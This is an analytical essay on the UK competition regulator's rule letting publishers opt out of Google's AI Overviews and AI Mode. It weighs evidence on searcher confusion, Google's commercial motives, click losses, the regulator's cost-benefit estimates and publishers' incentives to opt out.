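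If somebody asks how to clear weeds from a lawn and the leading gardening site has opted out, the AI Overview might be less useful without its advice. But nothing on the screen would show that a source was missing, so the searcher would have little reason to feel confused. Sites that use nosnippet are already absent from these answers. Google also told the CMA that its AI answers vary from one occasion to the next, so a source can drop out even when its owner has changed nothing.

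Searchers are more likely to notice that a page is missing from the AI summary when it ranks first in the links below. Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) called this mismatch a fragmented experience in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission from a research centre that urges caution in competition enforcement. They said publishers would have a "page-by-page veto" over AI answers if they could withdraw single pages. For support, they cited a 2012 article about search neutrality, published more than a decade before AI Overviews launched.

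The pages in the search results already often differ from those used in the AI overview, because query fan-out adds pages from related searches. Google told the CMA in February that overviews appear for a minority of queries, and the CMA's UK data for June 2025 showed the same.

The mismatch could confuse searchers if the withheld page disagreed with the summary. An overview might recommend a weedkiller just above a newspaper headline reporting that it came last in the newspaper's test. If the newspaper had not opted out, the model could have taken the test into account. This would happen only when the withheld page contained something important that the remaining pages lacked, but pages with such information are also the ones searchers would most want the model to use.

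Search already differs between countries, too. AI Overviews reached the UK four months after the United States, and much of the EU even later. Google could have widened these differences by applying publishers' choices only to answers shown in the UK, which is all the rule requires. The CMA noted that Google could comply more broadly, which would reduce its need for a separate British system. Google has since offered its opt-out control to site owners worldwide, which makes it less likely that Search in Britain will have gaps that it doesn't have elsewhere.

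Google had already said that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and show different links. What people see also depends on whether they pay. Google planned to limit some of the Search features it announced in May 2026 to paying subscribers at first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). Google's opt-out applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode together.

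### The argument that AI answers and results are merging

Google called Search "an integrated product" in February when it objected to reporting clicks for each feature. It said that it constantly adds and removes features, which compete with one another for space on the results page. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, developed the idea into an argument against the opt-out itself.

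CCIA's *Response to Consultation* called the distinction between AI Overviews and other results artificial, and said there was no reason to think it would or should be permanent. If the CMA required Google to handle data differently for each, Google would have a reason to keep them apart even when combining them would work better. If Google later combined them in a way the British rule didn't allow, it would have to hold back the new design everywhere or leave the UK with the old one. CCIA warned that over time the UK could end up with a "legacy service" while Americans got the latest version. It thought even a small loss of quality would outweigh the benefits of the rule, because people use Search so often.

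Auer and Oliveira Neto were more worried about competition. They argued that if many publishers withdrew, Google's answers would have gaps, while OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals could keep using the same pages without these obligations. They compared this with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which led Google to remove clickable maps and some embedded previews from its European results. They cited reports of a slower and more fragmented experience, but their source is Auer's own testimony to the US Congress. The comparison is also loose, because Google removed whole features in Europe, whereas an opt-out removes one site's material from a feature that stays in place.

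CCIA may well be right that AI answers and ordinary results will merge. It said one consequence is that, as AI spreads through Search, opting out of the AI features will become less distinct from opting out of Search. If so, publishers will be back where they were when noindex was their only complete protection. That would be a problem for publishers and a reason to strengthen or replace the rule, but it doesn't show that the opt-out would confuse searchers.

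A rule that froze the design of Search could affect searchers, but how seriously depends on how the rule defines the features it covers. The CMA defined them by their dependence on generative AI and did not fix their names, layout or position on the page. Google can therefore redesign the results page as it likes, provided it can keep pages that publishers have withheld out of the text it generates.

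That condition could still hinder some designs. If Google replaced every snippet with a model-written description of the page, pages that had opted out would have to keep their old snippets, and searchers would see two kinds of description in the same list. This inconsistency would be more visible than a missing source in an AI Overview, and Google might drop the idea to avoid it. But Google could instead use the descriptions only where they added something, as it already does with AI Overviews.

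### The redesign of 19 May 2026

Google gave both sides new evidence at its annual developer conference, 15 days before the CMA imposed the rule. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) described the biggest upgrade to its search box in more than 25 years. People could now search with images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. Google also joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what it called "one, seamless AI Search experience". A searcher could ask a question, get a results page with an overview, and from there ask a follow-up question in AI Mode.

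PPC Land reported in *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) that Google was also adding agents that keep working in the background after a user makes a request. AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users in about a year, so by then it was clearly more than an experiment alongside the main product.

The redesign supports CCIA's claim that the boundaries inside Search are temporary. In January, the CMA gave AI Overviews and AI Mode as its two examples of generative features. By June, people could move between them without starting again. A rule that applied only to products with those names could soon have become outdated.

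But both features that Google merged write answers with AI. Google kept those answers distinct from the ordinary results, and it told users that they would continue to get a range of results from Search. Two weeks later, it announced an opt-out control that could work only if Google could still tell AI answers from the rest of Search after the merger.

The launch is also some evidence against the prediction that the UK would be left behind. Google had known about the CMA's proposal since January and still said the combined experience was available worldwide. The newsletter AI Search Decoded's *Google I/O 2026 Debrief* (2026) listed France as the only exception. This is only a first test, because the rule had not yet taken effect and CCIA was predicting a gradual divergence. A better test will be whether AI features Google launches after 3 December 2026, when most of the rule took effect,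 reach the UK late.

In its June decision, the CMA responded to the redesign mainly by considering how it might affect publishers. It said it would monitor whether they could still get fair payment for their content and whether AI agents changed how Google used their pages. It did not narrow the opt-out, even though the features had merged.

### Why AI Overviews and AI Mode share one control

Several publishers wanted to be able to opt out of AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews, or the other way round. They told the CMA that the two features do different jobs and that separate controls would help them negotiate. DMG Media and the magazine trade body PPA also warned that a shared control would bundle the two features, so a publisher that felt it had to appear in AI Overviews because of their prominence would have to supply content to AI Mode too.

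Google replied that the two were increasingly working as a single experience. The CMA did not require separate controls, but its main reasons were the extra burden and the complexity for publishers, which had also led it to reject a separate fine-tuning control. It had seen no evidence that publishers needed separate controls to make a meaningful choice.

Searchers probably benefit from that decision. Suppose the gardening site could allow its pages in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode. Somebody might read an overview that uses the site's advice on digging out dandelions, then ask in AI Mode how deep to dig. Google couldn't use the same page to answer, so it would have to use another site, which might recommend a different method. After the May redesign, this could happen within what looks like one conversation.

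Google's argument that Search is an integrated product is therefore most convincing against separate controls for each AI feature, which the final rule doesn't require. Without them, a publisher that is happy to have a link in a short summary but doesn't want to supply material for a long conversation has to accept both or refuse both.

The CMA also changed its attribution rule after Google objected that crediting every page that contributed significantly to an answer could force it to show users dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. In June, the CMA dropped that expectation because it was ambiguous and such contributions were technically hard to identify. It also recognised that prescribing a particular design could make Search worse for users or hold back innovation.

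### What the CMA expected users to lose

The CMA considered whether opt-outs would make AI answers worse. With fewer pages to draw on, answers might become less reliable, and people might spend longer searching and trust the results less. The CMA noted that if British users spent even a few extra seconds on each affected AI Overview, the lost time could be worth millions of pounds a year.

The CMA nevertheless judged the risk of significant harm to be low, because Google's index is large and Google could pay important publishers to stay in. It also reasoned that people frustrated by Google's answers could try a rival AI assistant. The CMA gave another reason about how Google would respond if opt-outs led to more inaccurate answers, but blacked out the details.

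CCIA objected that the CMA had provided no evidence that the risk was low, and had not consistently weighed what users would lose against what publishers might gain. The first objection is largely fair, because the published part of the CMA's case is an argument about incentives and the size of the index, with no measurement of answers before and after sites withdraw. But Google could have measured this much more easily, and the publisher section of its February response contains no such figures either.

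CCIA also weakened the case for serious disruption. It reported that publishers at a CMA workshop on 11 February said few of them would use the control over time, because they wanted to appear in AI Overviews. If that is right, few sources will be missing from the answers. CCIA argued that British users would still bear the burden of a more complicated and distinctive system. That is possible, but this objection concerns engineering and delayed features rather than gaps in the answers.

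### Google's test without European news

Google has tested the effect of removing news publishers from Search itself, not only from AI answers. It ran the test while negotiating with publishers under the EU's copyright directive, and wanted to show that others had overestimated how much news was worth to Google.

Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a randomised controlled trial in which Google removed news publishers' pages from Search, Discover and Google News for a randomly chosen 1 per cent of users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Google says experiment shows news has 'no measurable impact' on ad revenue* that the test ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. Google said it chose a long period to give people time to adapt and change how they searched.

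Google had planned to include France in a test limiting users' access to news. A French magazine publishers' group took Google to court, and a Paris court suspended the test there, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Paris court suspends Google test limiting users' news access*.

The removal was close to complete. Google took out 13,409 web domains, and the number of times people saw or clicked on links to them fell by 96 to 99 per cent. These figures come from PPC Land's *Google's experiment shows news content has minimal impact on search revenue*, which also set out the effects on each service:

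- **Search.** Usage fell by 0.8 per cent, with no statistically significant change in advertising revenue.
- **Discover.** The number of daily users fell by 5.47 per cent and revenue by about 2 per cent.
- **Google News.** The number of daily users did not change significantly.

Google could not distinguish the experiment's effect on its total advertising revenue from zero. Liu, Google's director of economics, inferred in the company blog post *Our experiment on the value of European news content* that the lost usage came from searches that earned little or nothing.

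At first sight, the result seems to count against Google's January warning. Google removed thousands of news sites from every part of Search, a much more drastic change than leaving them out of AI answers, and almost everyone affected kept using it. If Search had become badly broken for them, more would probably have left.

But usage is a crude measure of a searcher's experience. Someone who failed to find a news story and then looked up a train time would still count as a daily user. People can also be confused or misinformed and still use Google, especially if they don't know what is missing. In Google's 2019 experiment with shorter news previews, searches increased because people had to look for the information in other ways. A company that counted only users and revenue could miss that extra effort or even mistake it for success.

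The larger fall in Discover suggests that the effect depends on how much a service relies on the missing material. Discover's feed has much less to offer without news. Most searches have nothing to do with the news, so the average for Search would hide a large effect on the few that do. Removing news might make no difference to an AI answer about lawn weeds but harm one about an election much more than the 0.8 per cent average would imply.

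Publishers and consultants also doubted whether Google had designed the test well enough to measure the value of news to its services (Maher, 2025, *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*). Google had a commercial interest in finding that news was worth little. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups more reliable, but the test measured usage and revenue, not accuracy. It also ended before Google brought AI Overviews to those countries, so it provides no direct evidence of how missing sources affect AI answers.

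### If many kinds of sites withdrew at once

The European test removed only one kind of site. A searcher who couldn't find a newspaper article about a new medicine could still find the manufacturer's page, a health charity or a discussion forum. With an opt-out, all of these could withdraw from AI answers at the same time. Neither the test nor the CMA's published reasoning measures the effect of that.

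The risk of fragmentation depends on whether sites opt out separately or together. Suppose three pages support a point in an AI answer and one site in ten opts out. If each site decides independently, the chance of losing all three pages is one in a thousand. If the three belong to publishers that always act together, the chance is one in ten. The answer is then a hundred times as likely to lose that point, even though the same share of sites has opted out.

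The CMA's argument that Google can substitute one page for another works well when publishers decide independently, but less well if a trade body advises all its members to opt out or publishers withdraw together to press Google over payment. The CMA expected better bargaining power for publishers to be one of the rule's benefits, so it can't treat coordinated withdrawal as a remote possibility. It did recognise that searches could become harder if a significant number of important publishers withdrew.

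Google could test for fragmentation before it happens. It says its systems can run tens of thousands of randomised trials a year. It could leave selected groups of sites out of AI answers for a small share of users, beginning with news and then adding shops, health sites and forums. Reviewers could check the answers for errors and missing information, and Google could count how often people had to search again. If quality fell sharply once several groups were missing, Google would have the evidence of fragmentation that it did not provide in January.

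The CMA plans to track how different types of publisher use the control. Those figures could show whether withdrawals are scattered across the web or concentrated among sites that cover the same subjects.

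## What Google and publishers stood to gain or lose

In January, Google presented its warning as a concern for people who use Search and didn't mention money. But an opt-out would let publishers withhold content that Google's AI had been using for free, or ask to be paid for it. A commercial motive would be a reason to ask for better evidence than Google gave, though it wouldn't make the warning false.

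### What free content is worth to Google

AI answers keep people on Google's pages, where the company sells advertising. In 2024 it began placing adverts in AI Overviews in the United States. Google can therefore earn money from a question about lawn weeds even if the searcher never visits a gardening site.

When Google tested Search without European news, its advertising revenue from Search hardly changed, which suggests that opt-outs by news publishers did not threaten that revenue. Few people who look up an election result are about to buy something. Sites that review lawnmowers or compare hotels may matter more, since advertisers pay well to reach their readers, but the test didn't cover them.

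Google also has to compete with chatbots. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes AI Overviews as a way to stop people taking their questions to assistants such as ChatGPT. The CMA thought Google had an advantage here, because the pages publishers supply for Search also make its AI cheaper to develop. Publishers also used Google-Extended less often than they blocked comparable crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A few told the CMA they hadn't used Google-Extended because they weren't sure how it worked.

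Google thought the rule was unfair to it instead. It told the CMA that parts of the rule could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The rule does apply only to Google, but sites could already block GPTBot without losing their place in Google's results, so OpenAI had faced refusals for years. An opt-out from AI answers brings Google closer to OpenAI's position.

Google may have worried more about having to pay for content than about losing any particular page. It already had some licensing deals, including one with the discussion site Reddit to use its content in AI models. The CMA expected the rule to give Google more reason to sign others, and counted this as a benefit, though it would be a new cost for Google.

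### The slides from April 2024

Slides that came to light in the American antitrust case are some direct evidence of what Google was thinking. Chetna Bindra, a product management executive at Google, prepared them in April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States, and they set out six options for publishers. Some coverage in May 2025 claimed more than the slides show.

Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024) recommended, at a minimum, keeping the existing controls and describing nosnippet more fully. Staff were to "silently update, no public announcement", and were not to tell publishers that nosnippet opted them out of training. The slides also recommended not saying that it opted them out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization", although a note added after a meeting said there might be flexibility on this.

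Tobitt (2025), in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, reported that Google preferred not to offer an opt-out from grounding because of monetisation, but the slide gives monetisation only as a reason for not *describing* nosnippet as an opt-out. That is still not reassuring, because Google knew that nosnippet did limit grounding. Its staff had money in mind when deciding how much to tell publishers about a control that already existed. It is unclear from the slide whose money was at stake. Google may have hoped to sell grounding to other businesses, or it may have expected publishers to start charging for it.

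The phrase "hard red line" is also less clear than the headlines suggested. Tobitt applied it to one option, which would have let publishers refuse grounding. Bloomberg's report, available in full as NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, used it more broadly to mean that any publisher that wanted to appear in Search would also have to let the AI features use its content. Bloomberg added an engineering reason, that Google had concluded giving publishers a choice would make training its models too complicated. On either reading, Google ruled out in 2024 something it offered to site owners worldwide in 2026.

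Google told Bloomberg that the document was an early list of options and "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions". That caution is fair for the list but less so for the recommendation, which appears under the heading "Aligned product recommendation". By November 2024, Google was advising publishers that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews to use nosnippet, much as the slides had proposed.

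The Justice Department wanted publishers to be able to opt out of each AI model and each AI product separately. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, testified in court on 6 May 2025 that every AI feature on the results page would then need its own model, according to NDTV. She said this would require a lot more hardware and make it harder to keep answers fast.

Her argument makes sense for training, because a model has either learned from a page or it hasn't. It is much weaker for grounding, where Google can give the same model different pages for different features. Judge Mehta declined to order an opt-out. According to Cohen and Davies, he thought the plaintiffs had not provided enough facts to support one and that it didn't fit the case closely enough.

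So Google was considering both complexity and money before AI Overviews launched. Neither Bloomberg nor Tobitt reported anything in the slides about searchers finding the results fragmented or confusing.

### How many clicks AI Overviews cost publishers

Publishers have a commercial interest in winning back the readers they think AI Overviews have taken. The best-known outside evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when the results page had an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

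Pew observed what people did but didn't control who saw a summary. Google shows summaries more often for long, question-like searches, and some of those searches might have led to fewer clicks even without a summary. The gap between 8 and 15 per cent therefore can't be attributed to the summary alone.

Google criticised Pew's method and said the searches it studied weren't representative. In August 2025, Reid wrote that total clicks from Search to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", meaning that the visitor didn't quickly return to Google. She gave no underlying figures. A stable total wouldn't show that AI Overviews have no effect, because people may click less often per search but search more, or clicks may move from newspapers and gardening sites to forums and video.

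Google had better evidence of its own. The CMA described an internal randomised controlled trial that compared searches showing an AI Overview with searches that would have triggered one but didn't show it. Both groups contained the same kinds of search, which addresses the main weakness in Pew's study. Clicks to publishers' sites fell when the overview appeared. The CMA redacted the size of the fall, along with something the experiment didn't take into account. It also redacted the effect across all searches, but suggested that the effect was what it was partly because most searches didn't produce an overview.

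The rate at which people clicked on links inside the overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, according to Google's figures, though the published version omits the rates themselves. The CMA thought changes in how Google displayed the links might partly explain the increase.

All of this measures what happens when an AI Overview appears. When a publisher opts out, the overview still appears, only without that publisher's page, and the effect of that could be quite different.

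The evidence on being left out is weaker. Cohen and Davies cite figures from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, showing that sites cited in an overview had almost three times the click-through rate on their ordinary links of sites that weren't cited. They take this as a sign of what a publisher would lose by opting out. But Google tends to cite pages that rank well, and those pages get more clicks with or without an overview. A publisher that opted out would keep its ranking, so it would probably lose less than the comparison implies.

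One publisher told the CMA that reliable reporting would let it test how AI Overviews affected its traffic and subscriptions, then adjust its settings.

### The CMA's sums

In January, the CMA roughly estimated the rule's costs and benefits for its proportionality test. It estimated UK publishers' digital revenue at £3.5 billion a year on one method and up to £9 billion on another, and assumed that the rule would support 0.2 per cent of this revenue. After discounting, the estimated benefit was between £6 million and £17 million a year.

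The larger benefit was to readers. People value free web pages at more than they pay for them, a difference economists call consumer surplus. The CMA took an academic estimate that this surplus was £33 billion to £121 billion a year for online content in the UK, kept the 29 per cent that corresponded to time spent outside the 12 largest platforms, and adjusted for inflation. Supporting 0.2 per cent of that adjusted figure would be worth £26 million to £94 million a year.

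Together the benefits came to between £32 million and £111 million a year, against direct costs to Google of up to £40 million. The CMA considered the cost estimate a reasonable upper limit. It considered the benefit estimate cautious because it had left out the social value of news and any gain in competition. The figures also leave out some possible harms, such as the time people might waste on poorer answers.

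At the low end, the costs exceed the benefits. The CMA also averaged the benefits over four years and the costs over five. Spreading both over five years reduces the benefits to roughly £26 million to £89 million. To cover costs of £40 million, the rule would then have to support about 0.3 per cent of publishers' revenue and readers' surplus on the lower estimates, or 0.09 per cent on the higher ones.

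Much therefore depends on the 0.2 per cent figure, which the CMA assumed rather than measured. It did check whether the figure was plausible. Google Search, excluding Discover, supplied about 28 per cent of news publishers' traffic. If revenue is proportional to traffic, publishers would need to protect about 0.7 per cent of those visits to protect 0.2 per cent of their revenue. The CMA then calculated what share of AI Overviews this represented, but redacted the result.

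Google objected that the CMA had overstated the benefits, mainly by overstating how much of news publishers' traffic comes from Google. The details are in a confidential annex. The objection has limited effect because the traffic share is used only to check the £32 million to £111 million estimate, not to calculate it. If Google supplied half as much traffic as the CMA thought, publishers would have to protect 1.4 per cent of their Google visits to get the same result, which is harder but not absurd.

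In June the CMA replied that the benefits it hadn't counted were probably larger than any overestimate, and that it didn't need to gather more evidence. A couple of respondents had called its estimate too low. The CMA's judgement is reasonable, but it leaves the case for the rule resting mostly on benefits that nobody has quantified. The figures show how small an effect would be enough to justify the cost, but they don't show that publishers will get even that much.

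### Who is free-riding on whom

Google's "free-rider's charter" complaint was about publishers that might allow grounding outside Search but refuse training. If every publisher did this, Google would have to send traffic to sites that had contributed nothing to the model.

The CMA decided against splitting Google-Extended, as Google wanted, but it neither endorsed nor directly answered Google's argument. It made the decision because it had seen no evidence that a split was needed to deal with its concerns about Google's advantage from search and the vagueness of the control.

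Inside Search, the final rule allows the combination Google objected to. A newspaper can use Google-Extended to refuse training and leave the Search Console setting unchanged, so that AI Overviews still link to it. Sites had been able to refuse Gemini training and stay in AI Overviews since the overviews launched, so Google had evidently already accepted some of this.

Calling such a publisher a free-rider is also a stretch, because its article supplies facts for the answer every time Google uses it for grounding, and the publisher gets a link in return. Google's argument is stronger when it concerns future models. If most publishers refused training, each could still hope that the others' pages would keep the models good enough to send it visitors.

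Cohen and Davies imagine a subscription newspaper that spends years investigating a politician and has opted out of AI Overviews. Rival papers write up the story without doing any reporting. Google can't use the original, so its overview draws on the rivals' articles and links to them. The rivals get credit for an investigation the newspaper paid for, and readers stay on Google.

Newspapers rewrote one another's scoops long before AI, and copyright doesn't generally protect facts. But with AI Overviews, readers may not need to visit any newspaper at all. An opt-out gives a publisher control over its pages, but not over the facts it has uncovered.

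### Why a publisher might not leave alone

Opting out is free, but a publisher isn't paid for doing it. Whether the publisher benefits depends on what other sites do, as an example with five gardening sites shows.

Suppose five sites, A to E, all have good pages about lawn weeds, and people search for the subject 10,000 times a month. Google needs pages from three sites to write a useful AI Overview, and otherwise doesn't show one. With an overview, people click on the ordinary results 800 times and on the overview's links 120 times. Without one, they click on the ordinary results 1,500 times. The five sites share the ordinary clicks equally, and the three sites in the overview share its clicks equally.

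The figures of 800 and 1,500 use Pew's percentages, as if the overview caused the whole difference. The other numbers are invented.

| Sites that opt out | Sites linked in the overview | Visits to each site that left | Visits to each site that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | – | 200 for A, B and C; 160 for D and E |
| A | B, C, D | 160 | 200 for B, C and D; 160 for E |
| A and B | C, D, E | 160 | 200 |
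| A, B and C | No overview | 300 | 300 |

If only A leaves the overview, it loses 40 visits a month, a fifth of its traffic from this search. Google replaces it with D, which gains those 40 visits, and the searcher gets much the same answer. A is no better off if B leaves too. The overview disappears only if C also leaves, and then all five sites get 300 visits, including D and E, which took no risk.

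Every site would like three of them to leave, but none wants to leave early, which is a collective-action problem. An agreement to leave together might solve it, but rival publishers that agreed to withhold their content could face legal action under competition law.

Google could also break up such a group cheaply, because once A, B and C have left, it needs only one of them to return. If it pays A slightly more than 100 visits are worth, A has a reason to do so. The overview then reappears with links to A, D and E, and B and C fall from 300 visits to 160.

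Real subjects are usually worse for publishers than the example. Hundreds of sites explain how to dig out a dandelion, and some, such as those run by weedkiller makers, want people to have the information even if they don't visit. Cohen and Davies argue similarly that political outlets funded by their owners to spread a message have good reason to stay in AI Overviews, while those that depend on their readers for income may leave. They also warn that opt-outs would make the answers less reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their prediction that publishers won't opt out, unless the few that leave have the best information.

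Some publishers could gain by opting out even if others stayed in. If the newspaper's test of five weedkillers exists nowhere else, an overview can't include the result without using the newspaper's article, and readers who want the result have to click through. That advantage lasts until another site repeats the findings. A subscription site may care more about keeping its best material scarce than about losing a few visits. One publisher told the CMA that it would withhold its higher-value content.

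The CMA recognised that publishers might not use the control much, especially if AI features became more central to Search. It argued that even a rarely used control would discipline Google, because publishers could threaten to use it. A few publishers told the CMA they expected to use the control or rely on it in negotiations. But the threat only gives a publisher leverage if losing its pages would hurt Google. Reddit or a newspaper with a steady supply of exclusives may get better terms, but the gardening site probably won't.

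This may also be why Google found a free opt-out easier to accept than separate crawlers. When one site leaves at a time, Google can usually replace it. Many sites would have blocked a new AI crawler from the start, and Google might have had to negotiate with a lot of them at once. The commercial explanation fits Google's choices at least as well as the technical one, but Google's motive remains uncertain because separate crawlers would also have been much more expensive to build.

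### Take-up and the pilot deals

The prediction that publishers won't leave is hard to test so far. Google has offered the control in the UK since June, but neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published how many sites have used it. The CMA plans to monitor use of the control, look at what stops publishers from using it, and follow their traffic and any deals they make with Google.

People in the industry seemed worried over the summer that few publishers would use the control. At a conference in London on 30 June, speakers urged publishers to experiment with it, and the audience heard that it would be a "travesty" if none did (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Publishers at the CMA's February workshop had reportedly expected few publishers to use it over time.

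Tobitt also noted a New York Post report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If the report is accurate, a publisher deciding whether to opt out has to weigh losing a payment as well as links. The terms resemble the payment to site A in the example, though Google may have had other reasons for them. For example, it would make little sense for Google to pay for content that the publisher was withholding from AI features.

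The deals could be a sign that the rule is working. Before the opt-out, Google didn't need to pay publishers to stay in AI Overviews, because they couldn't leave without giving up their snippets. If Google now pays them to stay, the right to refuse is worth money. The sums aren't public, so it's unclear whether they are fair. A few large payments also wouldn't help publishers outside the pilot.

The rule's ban on retaliation doesn't obviously stop Google from choosing its commercial partners according to whether they have opted out. The CMA anticipated this in January, when it proposed that Google report any contract that governed a publisher's use of the controls. In June it said it would treat deals as possible evidence that Google had more reason to pay. It would need to see the terms to tell a fair payment from pressure not to opt out.

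### Payment, or permission first

Many critics concluded that a free opt-out was the wrong remedy. DMG Media and Which?, a consumer group, asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. DMG, the Movement for an Open Web and the Music Publishers Association wanted an opt-in, which would require Google to get a publisher's permission before using its pages for AI. The Movement for an Open Web and Corint Media, which manages press publishers' rights, argued that publishers had let Google crawl their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results.

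Replacing the opt-out with an opt-in reverses the outcome in the example, even though publishers have the same two choices. With an opt-out, all five sites stay in the AI Overview because none wants to leave first. Suppose instead that all five start outside it, with 300 visits each. The first two can join without consequence, because Google still has too few pages to write an answer. If a third joined, Google could produce the overview, and that site's own visits would fall from 300 to 200, so it has no reason to join unless Google pays.

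That helps explain why the default matters so much to both sides. Cohen and Davies also expect inertia to keep publishers from opting out, particularly small ones without the staff to study Google's settings. But an opt-in wouldn't give publishers much power on subjects where enough other sites would join without payment. It would also leave out every site whose owner didn't know about the choice, including many that would have wanted the links.

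Cohen and Davies want Google to pay licence fees at the very least. They think the main harm is that AI Overviews keep readers on Google, and an opt-out wouldn't change that because Google could still make overviews from other sites' pages. A fee would return some of the money to whoever did the work. They don't explain how to calculate it, which is the difficult part, because an overview may combine ten pages without including the newspaper that uncovered the story. They point to EU copyright law as a warning, because it gave publishers the right to refuse or charge for the use of their content, but Google's bargaining power undermined that right.

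The CMA accepted that payments could raise Google's costs and that consumers might bear some of them in the short run, but it expected the benefit of better-funded publishers to outweigh this. It still left payment out of the rule and kept the opt-out. On permission, the CMA said its rule dealt with Google's market power and was separate from the government's work on AI and copyright.

In June the CMA acknowledged publishers' worry that they couldn't realistically leave AI Overviews, particularly after Google redesigned Search in May, but it still thought the rule would improve their bargaining position. It promised further measures, "if needed", to ensure "a fair exchange of value". It set no deadline and did not specify what would count as failure. The CMA won't learn much from low take-up alone, since publishers might stay in AI Overviews because Google has given them a good reason to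 or because leaving before others would hurt them too much.
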